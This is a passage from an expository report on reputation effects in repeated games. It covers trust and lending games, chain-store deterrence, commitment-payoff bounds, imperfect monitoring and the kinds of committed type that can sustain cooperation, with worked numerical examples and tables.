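For the same reason, trust never begins if the whole game is shorter than the final phase. In the two-round game with τ = 0.5 and a prior of 0.1, an opportunist trusted in round 2 would honour with probability 1/9. The overall chance of honouring would then be only 0.2, so the first truster declines, and the last does too. The first truster also declines in a three-round game, but trusts in a four-round game.

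(It makes no difference whether a new truster arrives each round or the same one returns. A returning truster might consider trusting at a loss in order to learn about the trustee, but the lesson would only bring the reputation up to the next threshold, where trusting is worth nothing on average. Kreps and Wilson report the same for a single competitor who can enter repeatedly.)

### The predicted path in a lending game

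Camerer and Weigelt ran a game of this kind in the laboratory for *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. Lenders decided eight times in succession whether to lend to a borrower, who could repay or renege. Most borrowers had payoffs that favoured reneging, and a few had payoffs that favoured repaying.

Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the version where a third of the borrowers preferred to repay. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, loses 100 if the borrower reneges, and gets 10 by not lending. An ordinary borrower gets 60 by repaying, 150 by reneging, and 10 without a loan. The trust threshold is therefore 110/140, or about 0.79. With that threshold and a prior of one third, the final phase lasts five of the eight rounds.

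An opportunistic borrower should always repay in the first three rounds. In rounds four to eight, if the lender lends, the borrower should repay with probabilities of about 0.81, 0.65, 0.58, 0.44 and 0. Lenders should always lend in the first four rounds, then lend with probability 0.64 in each later round as long as nobody has reneged or refused a loan.

### When betrayal happens

In this equilibrium, an opportunist rarely waits until the very last round to betray. The table shows how 10,000 long trust games end when τ is 0.5 and the prior is 0.1, for a temptation *g* of 1 and of 9.

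| How trust ends | *g* = 1 | *g* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee betrays in round 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Trustee betrays in round 3 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Trustee betrays in round 2 | 500 | 1,620 |
| Trustee betrays in round 1 | 125 | 729 |
| A truster withholds trust after a clean record | 5,250 | 1,322 |
| Trustee honours to the end | 125 | 729 |

Fewer than 3% of the betrayals take place in the last round with *g* = 1, and about 9% with *g* = 9. An opportunist who waits until then risks that trusters will stop trusting first. Of the 9,000 opportunists in the column for *g* = 1, nearly half never betray anyone, because a truster turns them away first.

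Committed trustees suffer from this too. Each column has 1,000 of them, and with *g* = 1 only 125 keep the trusters' trust until the end, while the other 875 lose it without having done anything wrong.

In the model, trusters hesitate less when the temptation is larger, because an opportunist facing a larger temptation needs a better prospect of future trust to keep honouring. Real trusters might well become warier instead, in which case opportunists would betray sooner than in the table. The length of the final phase does not depend on *g*, only on the prior and on what trusters stand to gain and lose.

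### If people can make mistakes

So far a single betrayal has ended cooperation, because a committed trustee never betrays. But a late payment may be a mistake, or the cheque may have been lost in the post. Schmidt analyses a version of the lending game in which a player's choice is sometimes replaced by one of the two moves, picked at random. Lenders see only the resulting move, not what the borrower intended.

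Lenders then interpret a default in light of the borrower's reputation. If the reputation was excellent, the default looks like an accident and the next lender may still lend, but if it was doubtful, the lending ends. This is closer to how banks treat customers, but it weakens the pressure on opportunists to repay. In the second-to-last round, a borrower with a very high reputation can default on purpose and still expect another loan.

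Schmidt also shows that pooling becomes fragile. If both types always intended to repay, lenders would treat any default as an accident and learn nothing from it. Opportunists would then default, since they would face no penalty. In the second-to-last round, opportunists can therefore always intend to repay only in the special case where repayment leaves the last lender exactly indifferent. If chance intervenes more than about 29% of the time, they do not intend to repay in that round at all, because the reward of a further loan is too uncertain.

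### How long the final phase lasts

In Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), the length of the chain store's final phase doesn't depend on the total number of rounds. It equals the logarithm of the prior divided by the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1. In the trust game that number is τ, and rounding the result up gives the lengths below.

| Trust threshold τ | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.001 |
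|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |

If the trusters' prior is ten times smaller, the phase lasts about three rounds longer when τ is 0.5 and about ten rounds longer when τ is 0.8, because its length grows with the logarithm of 1/prior. In the tit-for-tat proof, the number of final rounds left uncovered grew in proportion to 1/prior itself. The games differ, but a small prior looks like much less of an obstacle in an exact solution than under a loose bound.

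A high threshold is a much more serious obstacle. When τ is close to 1, the final phase lasts roughly (1 + *l*/*c*) times the natural logarithm of 1/prior, so doubling the truster's possible loss nearly doubles its length. With τ = 0.99, the truster can lose 99 times as much as they can gain. At a prior of 0.01, a game of 400 such rounds would be too short for any trust.

Even in a longer game, trust at this threshold would usually break down soon after the 459-round final phase begins, more than 400 rounds before the end. A trustee honours trust with a probability of about 99% each time, but from the phase's second round onwards each truster withholds trust with probability 1/(1 + *g*), and one refusal is enough to end trust. On average, trusters trust in about nine rounds of the phase if *g* is 9, and in about two if *g* is 1.

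### Occasions count, not calendar time

The final phase is measured in rounds, and a round can last any length of time. To illustrate this, Kreps and Wilson imagine a chain that faces one competitor over a fixed period, then let the two meet *K* times as often for stakes 1/*K* as large. The chain still needs the same number of remaining chances to demonstrate toughness, but they now fit into 1/*K* of the time. As *K* grows, the competitor stays out until "the very last instant".

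The trust game behaves the same way. If a borrower and a lender with τ = 0.5 and a prior of 0.1 deal once a year, the last four years are uncertain. If they deal once a week for a fifty-second of the amount, only the last four weeks are uncertain, and the lender has less at risk each time. The threshold does not change, because *l* and *c* shrink by the same factor.

A round can build the trustee's reputation only if the truster trusts, the trustee is tempted to betray that trust, and later trusters see what happens. The trustee gains no reputation from a year in which nobody relies on them, or from private dealings that future trusters never hear about.

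Kreps and Wilson point out that in continuous time there is an equilibrium with complete deterrence even if everybody knows that the chain is not tough. No such equilibrium exists with separate rounds, however short. They rely on the continuous version only when the prior probability that the chain is tough is positive, where it is the limit of what happens as rounds get shorter.

When a chain store faces the same competitor throughout the game, the competitor may also have a reputation to protect, because the chain is unsure whether it would enter even if a fight were certain. The two then play a game of chicken in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in. Each has a small chance of giving in at any moment, and both lose money in the meantime. An opportunistic chain can no longer count on keeping its rival out for most of the game. If a new competitor arrives in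 each round instead, each plays only once and has little reason to pretend that it would enter despite a certain fight.

If players value later payoffs less, it also matters how soon they can next benefit from their reputation. Milgrom and Roberts find that a chain will bear higher costs for its reputation if it has more markets left to protect or less delay between them. They suggest that social mobility may weaken the incentive to be honest, since people who move frequently have fewer chances to benefit from a good reputation.

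In the trust game, this effect has a sharp limit. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction β of the same payoff now. Even an opportunist who could count on being trusted forever would betray at once if β were below *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 0.9 when *g* is 9. If β is above this limit, the final phase is as long as it would be without discounting, but trusters have to trust more often during it to make honouring worthwhile. If β is below the limit, opportunists betray at the first opportunity, so trusters trust a newcomer only if the prior is at least τ.

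## What a reputation guarantees a patient player

The exact solutions of 1982 each apply to one game with one committed type, and changing either means redoing the calculation. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) instead gives a lower bound on a patient player's payoff. In its model, one player stays for the whole game and meets a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen everything that happened before. A sufficiently patient opportunist earns at least almost as much as it could by publicly binding itself to the fixed action of its choice, an amount economists call the commitment payoff, or the Stackelberg payoff. This result requires the opponents to assign some positive prior probability, however small, to a committed type who always takes that action.

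### A firm and its customers

The theorem applies most directly when both sides move at once. Suppose that in every round a firm makes a product of high or low quality while a new customer decides whether to buy it, neither knowing the other's choice. All later customers see what the firm made, even if the customer didn't buy it. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Customer buys | Customer declines |
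|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 4/3, −4 | 1/3, 0 |

(The firm's payoffs are those of a game in Pei (2023), in *Lecture 1*, rescaled so that a firm making high quality gets 1 with a sale and 0 without one. The customers here are harder to please than Pei's.)

Low quality always saves the firm 1/3. A customer who expects high quality with probability *p* gets *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average by buying, so the trust threshold τ is 0.8. In a single encounter, the firm chooses low quality, the customer declines, and the firm gets 1/3. If the firm could commit to high quality, the customer would buy and the firm would get 1, its commitment payoff.

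When everybody knows the firm's motives and there is no last round, a patient firm's payoff can be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on the equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem rules out all but the top of that range.

### Counting the refusals

Let μ be the prior probability that the firm is a committed type that always makes high quality, and suppose an opportunistic firm copies this type in every round. Customers may still decline to buy for a while. The proof bounds how many times they can do so.

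Take any round, and let *p* be the probability that the customer gives to high quality, counting every type the firm might be. The firm then makes high quality. As in the chain-store game, Bayes' rule then gives

new reputation = old reputation / *p*.

The customer's choice does not enter the formula because the customer doesn't know the firm's type and so cannot reveal anything about it (Manea, 2016, *Reputation*).

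Since *p* is at most 1, the firm's reputation never falls while it makes high quality. If the customer declined, *p* was at most τ, and the reputation has been multiplied by at least 1/τ. After *k* refusals it is at least μ/τ^*k*. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so

*k* ≤ ln μ / ln τ.

With μ = 0.01 and τ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 20.6. Each refusal multiplies the reputation by at least 1.25, so it rises from 0.01 to at least 0.09 after ten refusals and 0.87 after twenty. A twenty-first is impossible because it would raise the reputation, which is a probability, above 1. Pei rounds 20.6 up to 21, as do the calculations below.

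The previous section's table also gives 21 as the length of the final phase for the same prior and threshold. Both are the number of times a reputation can grow by a factor of 1/τ before it reaches 1. The refusals here can come at any time, or not at all, whereas the rounds in the trust game's final phase had to come at the end.

### From refusals to payoffs

The discount factor β is again the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Theorists compare streams of payoffs using a weighted average in which each round counts β times as much as the one before and the weights add up to 1. The first *k* rounds then have total weight 1 − β^*k*, and all later rounds together have weight β^*k*.

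For the firm, the worst case is that all the refusals come at the beginning, where they weigh most. If *u* is the commitment payoff and *w* the worst payoff the firm can get in a round while copying, copying brings at least

β^*k* · *u* + (1 − β^*k*) · *w*.

In the example *u* is 1 and *w* is 0, so the guarantee is β²¹, or about 0.81 if β is 0.99 and 0.98 if β is 0.999. An opportunist earns at least this much in every equilibrium, even one in which it doesn't copy the committed type, because it would switch to copying if its equilibrium plan earned less.

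| Prior μ | Rounds lost, at most | Guarantee, β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The column for β = 0.9 is uninformative, because the firm can always get 1/3 by producing low quality and ignoring its reputation. At a prior of 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than this only if β is above about 0.95.

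The size of the prior hardly affects what a patient firm is guaranteed. Wolitzky points out that the shortfall is roughly proportional to (1 − β) times the logarithm of the prior, so the prior can be far smaller than 1 − β without making the shortfall large. If customers give the committed type one chance in a million, they can refuse at most 62 times, and a firm with β = 0.999 is still guaranteed 0.94. A high threshold again lowers the guarantee much more. With τ = 0.99 and a prior of 0.01, the guarantee at β = 0.999 drops to 0.63.

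The argument still holds when the last round is known. In a game of 300 rounds without discounting, a firm that always makes high quality loses at most 21 rounds, no matter when they occur, so its payoff averages at least 0.93 per round.

### Fewer assumptions than in 1982

The bound holds in every Nash equilibrium, whereas the 1982 results needed sequential equilibrium, which requires assumptions about what people would believe after events that nobody expected. An opportunist who copies the committed type produces the same record as the committed type, and customers gave that record a positive probability from the start. Bayes' rule therefore determines their beliefs at every step. Wolitzky notes that the proof does not even require equilibrium, only that customers respond sensibly to some plan the firm might have and that the firm responds sensibly to the customers' behavior.

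The bound also holds with any number of other types. Customers might suspect the firm of being a habitual cheat, of alternating between good and bad years, or of following some rule nobody has written down. The proof combines all these possibilities into the single probability *p* and doesn't need to separate them. However, the right committed type must be among the possibilities.

### A guarantee of income, not of conduct

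The theorem does not imply that a patient firm convinces its customers that it is principled, or that it then behaves as a principled firm would. Pei lists both ideas among common misunderstandings.

Customers don't have to become convinced that the firm is principled to buy from it. With pooling, its reputation stays at 0.01 forever, and customers buy because they know what the firm will do, whatever its motives.

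The firm also doesn't have to behave well. An opportunist may find it best to reveal itself in the first round. Exposure ended cooperation in the finite games, but it doesn't have to when there is no last round.

Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, show that a very patient opportunistic firm can take the commitment action in equilibrium with any frequency between a certain minimum and 100%. The minimum comes from two requirements, that customers buy only when buying is worthwhile and that the firm earns at least its commitment payoff.

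In the example the minimum is about 73%. Play can be divided into blocks of eleven rounds. In ten of them the firm makes high quality with probability 0.8, which is just high enough for customers to be willing to buy, and they do. The firm earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4/3, or about 1.07, in each of these rounds. In the eleventh it makes low quality, nobody buys, and it earns 1/3. It averages exactly 1 over the block, so it would gain nothing by imitating the honest firm. The customers gain nothing either, since they break even on average when they buy and get 0 when they don't.

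So the theorem protects the player who has the reputation, but the people who rely on that player may not benefit at all. The minimum is higher when customers are more demanding. If they lost only as much from low quality as they gain from high quality, τ would be one half and the minimum would fall to 40%. Li and Pei infer that a government could raise the minimum by taxing buyers of the premium product or subsidising buyers of the basic one, since either makes customers insist on better odds. The firm could then lose more rounds at the start. With a prior of 0.01, it could lose up to 21 rounds if τ is 0.8, compared with 7 if τ is 0.5. Pei leaves open whether long games with a fixed end would narrow the range of possible conduct.

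### Players who never get a chance

In the example, later customers see what the firm made even when nobody bought it, but in the trust game, a trustee whom nobody trusts has no chance to show good conduct.

Suppose the trustee has a 10% prior chance of being principled, and trusters need a 50% chance of being honoured before they will trust. If they expect an opportunist to betray, they all refuse. The trustee then never gets to show that it would honour trust, however patient it is. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the trustee gets 0, compared with a commitment payoff of 1. The proof fails here at its first step, because after a refusal trusters see no action that could surprise them.

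Fudenberg and Levine therefore weaken the bound for games in which the players move in turn. The weaker version allows opponents to hold a wrong belief about the long-lived player as long as nothing they observe contradicts it. In the trust game, the guaranteed payoff is then no higher than 0. Sequential equilibrium does rule out a complete absence of trust in the long finite games of the last section, because it also requires the trustee to act sensibly if someone unexpectedly trusts them. The full bound still holds in the chain-store game, where firms enter if they doubt the chain will fight, and the chain can then fight them.

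When customers can stay away, reputation can leave the long-lived player worse off. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) study games in which anything the long-lived player might do to attract customers could also look like the mark of a bad type. A surgeon, for example, may want to operate only when necessary, but patients cannot tell a necessary operation from one done out of greed. To avoid looking greedy, the surgeon may operate too seldom, and then patients have no reason to come. The surgeon would be better off if patients had no doubt about the surgeon's motives. Ely and colleagues find that reputation can be harmful in this way even if the ideal committed type is likely relative to the other committed types, provided that all of them are unlikely.

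### When observers can be mistaken

If customers see only imperfect reports of quality, a bad report no longer proves that a firm is an opportunist, and its reputation may not rise after a good one. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine proved that the guarantee still holds for a patient player, as long as the reports let customers tell the actions apart in the long run. The reputation of a firm that copies the committed type goes up and down but rises on average, and with high probability customers expect something very different from what the firm is doing in only a limited number of rounds.

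The same method works for committed types that randomize. The firm in the example would do best by committing to provide high quality slightly more than 80% of the time. Customers would still buy, and the firm would earn almost 1.07. If customers think such a type is possible, a patient firm can guarantee itself nearly that much, which is more than a firm whose motives everybody knows can earn in any equilibrium.

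*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) gives an example in which a firm benefits from customers' doubt about its motives because they observe its effort imperfectly. The firm's commitment payoff is 2, and it gets 1 in a single encounter. Suppose customers receive a good report 90% of the time after high effort and 20% of the time after low effort. A firm known to be an opportunist then gets at most about 1.86 in equilibrium, because customers have to punish bad reports to keep its effort high, and some bad reports follow high effort. If there is a small chance that the firm is committed to high effort, a patient firm gets almost 2 in every equilibrium.

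The gain does not last. Cripps and colleagues prove that if every report can follow every action, customers will eventually learn that an opportunistic firm is opportunistic, with probability 1. After many rounds they have settled expectations, and a single bad report hardly changes them. Slacking once therefore costs the firm almost nothing, so it slacks, and later it does so again. Each lapse is too small to matter, but together they give the firm away. (With perfect observation a reputation can be permanent, since the first lapse would expose the firm and bring on a bad equilibrium.)

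A firm can be sure of almost its full commitment payoff even though it is sure to lose its reputation, because the average payoff is calculated from the first round and depends mostly on the early ones. For a firm with β = 0.99, all the rounds after round 1,000 together have less than one part in 20,000 of the total weight. The firm can therefore do very well by this measure and still have lost its reputation by the time most of its customers arrive. Cripps and colleagues argue that the long run matters more to a social planner who cares about those customers, and to an analyst who doesn't know how old a relationship is.

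They also suggest that old reputations survive outside the model because people keep getting new reasons for doubt, such as when a firm changes hands or a government loses an election. Wolitzky describes later work in which there is a small chance in every round that the long-lived player's type is redrawn. The guarantee then holds at every point in the game, with the prior effectively multiplied by that chance. If the prior is 0.01 and the chance of a new draw is one in a thousand, the effective prior is 0.00001. By the count used above, up to 52 rounds would be lost, and the guarantee at β = 0.999 would be about 0.95.

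### Short memories

In the proof, a reputation builds up over the whole record, but buyers on a trading site may see only a seller's recent ratings. The effect of this limit depends on when cheating is most profitable.

Reputations can move in cycles if the gain from exploiting people is larger when they are more trusting. Wolitzky describes a model in which trust rises gradually with the time since the last exploitation. Once the remembered record contains no exploitation, the long-lived player exploits everybody as much as possible, and the cycle starts again.

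Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, assumes the opposite, that low effort saves a seller less when the customer buys than when the customer does not. Customers see how often the seller made low effort in the last *K* rounds, but not in which rounds, and they don't know how long the game has been going on. A patient seller can then secure the commitment payoff even if *K* is 1. If effort is worthwhile to win back customers who distrust the seller, it is even more worthwhile when customers already trust the seller. A seller therefore never gives up a clean record and later rebuilds it. In an endless game, this means a seller with a clean record slacks in at most one round, so customers can rely on a clean record when they see one.

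A longer memory can make customers worse off. Suppose the seller slacks once every ten rounds and customers remember ten rounds. Every customer sees one lapse and knows that the seller is an opportunist, but still expects high effort with probability 0.9. If customers buy whenever that probability is at least 0.8, the seller loses no sales by slacking. If customers instead remember four rounds and the seller slacks once every four, the probability is only 0.75, so customers don't buy and the seller's plan fails. Pei proves that customers get close to their best possible outcome in every equilibrium only if their memory is below some cutoff. The seller's guarantee also depends on what customers observe. In another of Pei's models, where customers see the exact order of recent actions and the choice of at least one earlier customer, a patient seller can end up with the minimum payoff.

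### Opponents who come back

The theorem assumes that each opponent plays only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an opponent defects whatever the long-lived player does. The best fixed action to commit to is therefore defection, and the theorem guarantees only the mutual-defection payoff of 0. Copying tit-for-tat is worthwhile only because the same opponent will be there in the next round to be rewarded or punished.

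But an opponent who returns also has more to worry about. A one-time customer needs to consider only what the firm will do now, while a long-term partner must also consider how the firm would react if the partner changed course. A record of good behaviour may contain no evidence about that reaction. In Wolitzky's example, the opponent suspects that the player will behave well until the opponent responds, then punish the opponent for responding. Such an opponent never responds, so the suspicion is never tested, however long the good behaviour lasts.

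*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, by Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, shows that occasional mistakes in the opponent's moves help a player establish a reputation. Because of these mistakes, every reward and punishment in the player's strategy will occasionally take effect, and the opponent will learn the whole strategy. The result requires a wide range of committed types and a player much more patient than the opponent, and the gap in patience must be larger when mistakes are rarer.

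They apply it to the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used at the start of this report, in which steady cooperation gives each player 1. If each move has a small probability ε of being reversed, the more patient player gets close to 3/2 − 2ε in every equilibrium, or about 1.4 when ε is 0.05. That player can get this much by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the other always cooperates. The less patient player gets little more than mutual defection would give. The most valuable reputation against a long-lived opponent is therefore one for cooperating about half the time and punishing an opponent who doesn't go along with this.

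Between equally patient players, the guarantee can disappear even when their interests coincide. Wolitzky reports a game in which both players get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each may be a type committed to that action. If the chance of commitment is small enough and the players are patient enough, there are still equilibria in which both get almost nothing. Persuading the other player takes time, and a more patient opponent will hold out for longer. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, finds that binding contracts do not settle the matter either, because the outcome then depends on the relative probabilities of the various committed types.

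## Which kinds of committed type produce the result

In the prisoner's dilemma, the committed type played tit-for-tat, and in the trust game it always honoured trust. In everyday language, both are principled, and so are people who simply like cooperating and people who keep their principles until they can gain enough by breaking them. These types have different effects, and the table shows whether a small chance of meeting each one can sustain cooperation in a long game with a known last round and constant stakes.

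| The player might be someone who ... | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | No | Yes |
| reciprocates | Yes | Yes |
| enjoys mutual cooperation | Only if both players might be like this, and even then not for certain | Yes |
| has principles up to a price | Only if the price exceeds the temptation and the principle is reciprocity | Only if the price exceeds the temptation |

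### Unconditional cooperation

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that a type who cooperates in every round has no effect on how ordinary players behave in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Column defects in round 1 whatever Row's reputation is, because defecting gives Column a higher payoff against both this type and an opportunist. A good reputation therefore doesn't benefit Row in round 2, an opportunist who copied this type would only invite exploitation, and the backward induction runs as before.

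In the trust game, the best reply to someone who always honours trust is to trust them, so a reputation for honouring trust is worth having. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) makes the same point about a firm that might be committed to high effort.

### Reciprocity

Tit-for-tat succeeds in the prisoner's dilemma because it makes Row's next move depend on Column's current one, which gives Column a reason to cooperate. In the trust game, the trustee already moves second, so a trustee who answers trust with good faith acts just like one who always honours it.

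Tit-for-tat requires the same two players to meet again. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) instead studies reciprocators who meet a new partner each time and respond to that partner's record. Everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma twice, first as a junior with a senior partner and later as a senior with a junior one. A junior who exploits a cooperating senior gets a mark, which the next partner sees. Honest players cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. Opportunistic seniors always defect, but opportunistic juniors may cooperate to keep a clean record.

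If exploiting a cooperator yields three times the payoff of mutual cooperation, their formulas imply that no opportunist cooperates in equilibrium unless at least half the population is honest. With only two encounters in a lifetime, a small share of honest people cannot induce opportunists to cooperate, as it can in a long game.

If between one half and two thirds of people are honest, there are two stable outcomes. Either all opportunistic juniors cooperate with unmarked seniors or none do, depending on what people expect. When 55% of people are honest, cooperation takes hold only if people expect more than about 45% of opportunistic juniors to cooperate. When 65% are honest, expecting 6% to cooperate is enough.

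### Enjoying mutual cooperation

What a tit-for-tat player wants to do in one round depends on what the partner did before. Kreps and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the payoffs within a single round could also sustain cooperation. In their Model 2, a player has a small probability of getting less from exploiting a cooperator than from cooperating with one, so the temptation payoff *a* is below 1.

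If only one player might be the type who enjoys mutual cooperation, both players defect in every round. The other player is certain to have ordinary payoffs and so defects in the last round, regardless of either player's reputation. A player who enjoys mutual cooperation gains nothing from cooperating alone, and so defects in that round too. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can change this, so both defect then as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

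Kreps and colleagues find that if each player might be like this, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. If either player defected, the other would conclude that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both would defect from then on. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, even if one excludes implausible beliefs.

Even players who enjoy mutual cooperation will cooperate only if they expect the other player to. Suppose such a player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0.5 from exploiting a cooperator, −0.5 from being exploited and 0 from mutual defection. In the last round, this player cooperates only if they think the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Two players who were certain that both enjoyed cooperating could therefore still defect, because each expected the other to defect.

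A trustee does not face this problem, because the truster has already trusted by the time the trustee chooses. The last truster's decision also depends on the trustee's reputation, whereas an ordinary player in the prisoner's dilemma defects in the last round no matter what. In the trust game, doubt about one side's payoffs is therefore enough. (As in the chain-store game, one has to assume that good conduct never makes a player look worse.)

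### Principles with a price

Some people would keep a promise if breaking it gained them a little, but break it if they stood to gain a lot. In the trust game, a trustee behaves like a committed type if only a gain larger than the temptation *g* would make them betray. A trustee who would betray for less than *g* is another opportunist, though perhaps a less eager one. If everybody knows that every possible trustee would gain by betraying in round 1, even if some would gain very little, the last truster declines whatever the record shows, and by backward induction so does every earlier truster.

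Without a known last round, differences in temptation do matter. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, analyses an endless trust game in which every type of trustee gains something by betraying, but only the trustee knows how much. Let *g*₀ be the smallest temptation that trusters think possible. On the payoff scale used here, the most that a very patient trustee with temptation *g* can earn per round in any equilibrium is about

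[1 + (1 − τ)*g*] / [1 + (1 − τ)*g*₀].

With τ = 0.5 and *g* = 1, the formula gives 1 if everybody knows the trustee's temptation, the same as honest dealing earns. It gives 1.43 if trusters think the temptation might be only 0.1. The probability of this less tempted type does not appear in the formula. The less tempted type gains nothing from the trusters' doubt, because there is no even less tempted type for it to imitate.

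In the equilibria Pei constructs, even the least tempted type sometimes betrays. A betrayal therefore doesn't prove that the trustee is one of the more tempted types, and a trustee who has used up a good reputation can rebuild it. The trusters gain little from this. In the example, a trustee whose temptation is between the lowest and highest possible honours trust in about 48% of rounds, betrays it in another 48% and is not trusted in the rest.

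A player committed to keeping its word must also decide what to promise. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, consider an honest type that chooses its promises shrewdly but keeps them whenever it can. In their example, high quality is cheap for a firm to make in half of all rounds and expensive in the others. If the firm always made high quality, it would earn 1 in the cheap rounds and −1 in the expensive ones, for an average of 0. If it promised high quality only in the cheap rounds and was believed, it would average 0.5.

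An opportunist may not be able to get this by copying the honest type. If customers take any promise of high quality as a sign of an opportunist, honest firms promise low quality and deliver it, which gives customers no reason to change their minds, and every firm earns 0. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm avoids this outcome if circumstances sometimes rule out some of its actions, because an honest firm must then sometimes make each kind of promise. The proof also requires that the firm usually know in advance what it will be able to deliver, and that customers see little more than whether it kept its past promises. If customers see every past promise and action, the result can fail, because an opportunist who wants to look honest must then also promise what an honest firm would have promised.

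### When both players know that no committed type is present

Cooperation can survive even if neither player believes that the other is committed to anything. Kreps and colleagues show this by extending their tit-for-tat model to three possible states. Row is the tit-for-tat type in state 1 and opportunistic in states 2 and 3. Row always knows its own type but cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Column recognises state 3 but cannot tell state 1 from state 2.

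Suppose state 3 is almost certain. When it occurs, Column knows that Row is an opportunist, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping that Column doesn't know. Column could expose the pretence but does better by going along with it.

In a fourth state, Row is opportunistic, Column knows this, and Row knows that Column knows. But Column cannot tell this state from state 3, so it isn't sure that Row knows. Row keeps up the pretence even though it knows Column isn't fooled, and Column responds as if it were. Kreps and colleagues note that one could add such layers of knowledge forever. Cooperation lasts until near the end as long as Row's opportunism is not common knowledge.

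This lets cooperation survive private discoveries about a player's motives, but a public discovery can end it. If Row admitted its motives to Column, backward induction would apply from that moment, even if Column already knew them.

### Almost any outcome has a type to support it

A theorist who is free to choose the committed type can produce almost any result. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for games with a known end. For any average payoffs that two players could reach together and that give each of them more than they can secure alone, some committed type, however rare, supports an equilibrium with approximately those payoffs if the game is long enough.

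In the prisoner's dilemma, the committed type follows the desired pattern as long as both players have kept to it, and defects forever after any departure. Suppose the pattern has both players cooperate in three rounds out of five, and Row exploit Column in the other two. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −1, Row averages 1.4 and Column 0.2. If each player has a 10% chance of being committed to this pattern, then by Fudenberg and Maskin's method both follow it until about 150 rounds from the end. An opportunistic Column tolerates the exploitation because breaking the pattern would gain it at most 2, and nothing afterwards. With the same payoffs and 10% prior but a tit-for-tat committed type, the players cooperate almost throughout.

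In some games, players can force each other's payoffs below what they would get in a single encounter. To cover these lower payoffs as well, Fudenberg and Maskin need a committed type with a more elaborate rule, which punishes a departure for a limited number of rounds and then returns to the pattern. Their proof requires players to believe, near the end of the game, that anyone who departs from this rule is the committed type. Kreps objected that an opportunist has more reason to depart from the rule than the committed type does. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by letting the committed type make occasional mistakes in those rounds. Opportunists make none in the equilibrium, so the required belief follows from Bayes' rule.

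The tit-for-tat theorem covers every equilibrium, so the theory makes a prediction once someone specifies the types. Because the outcome depends on the type, Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging each outcome by how believable the type behind it is. Many people have met someone who returns like for like, but few would expect to meet someone committed to exploiting others in exactly two rounds out of five. This is a reasonable way to choose among outcomes, but it relies on knowledge of people that the theory does not supply.

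### How far the replies go

Levine and Fudenberg give the most direct answer, because their payoff bound allows any other types alongside the right one. But the bound assumes a new opponent in every round, and in the trust game it guarantees the trustee nothing.

When the opponent also plays repeatedly, one committed type can cancel out the reputation benefit of another. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which player 1 has a best action to commit to, and both players get 10 if player 2 plays a best response to it. Player 2 thinks that player 1 is ordinary with probability 0.8, always takes this action with probability 0.1, and takes it only while player 2 keeps to an established pattern with probability 0.1. If player 2 breaks the pattern, this last type switches to an action that leaves player 2 with at most 1.

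Under the pattern, player 2's payoffs alternate between 10 and 9, averaging about 9.5. Trying for 10 every time would bring at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so player 2 never tries. Player 1, who does badly in every second round, can average little more than 1. Mailath and Samuelson conclude that strong results about two long-lived players need either special games or special types.

The bound also may not hold when opponents are affected by who the player is as well as by what the player does. For example, an investor may care about a manager's competence as well as this year's decisions. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (2020) shows that other strategic types can then undermine the bound if the committed types are much rarer than those strategic types.

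Evolution could explain where the types come from. Guttman's model, in which rational players and tit-for-tat types evolve together, predicts more voluntary cooperation in societies where people seldom move away. That prediction is testable, but confirming it would not show that his explanation is the right one, since Milgrom and Roberts also expected mobility to weaken honesty, without appealing to evolution. An evolutionary account of tit-for-tat also does not show that people expect no other types, so it does not answer the objection.

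Weinstein and Yildiz reply to a different complaint, that committed types are irrational. They prove that any committed type can be given a "twin" who follows the same rule in order to maximise an ordinary sum of payoffs from each round. The twin does not know its own payoffs. It expects to get 0 against an ordinary opponent whatever it does, so it chooses its actions in case the opponent is one of several very unlikely types. It believes that these types would reward it for following the rule, and that their moves would reveal which action gives the higher payoff in the last round. Ordinary players face the same problem whether they might meet the twin or the original, and an observer could hardly tell the two models apart from the way people play.

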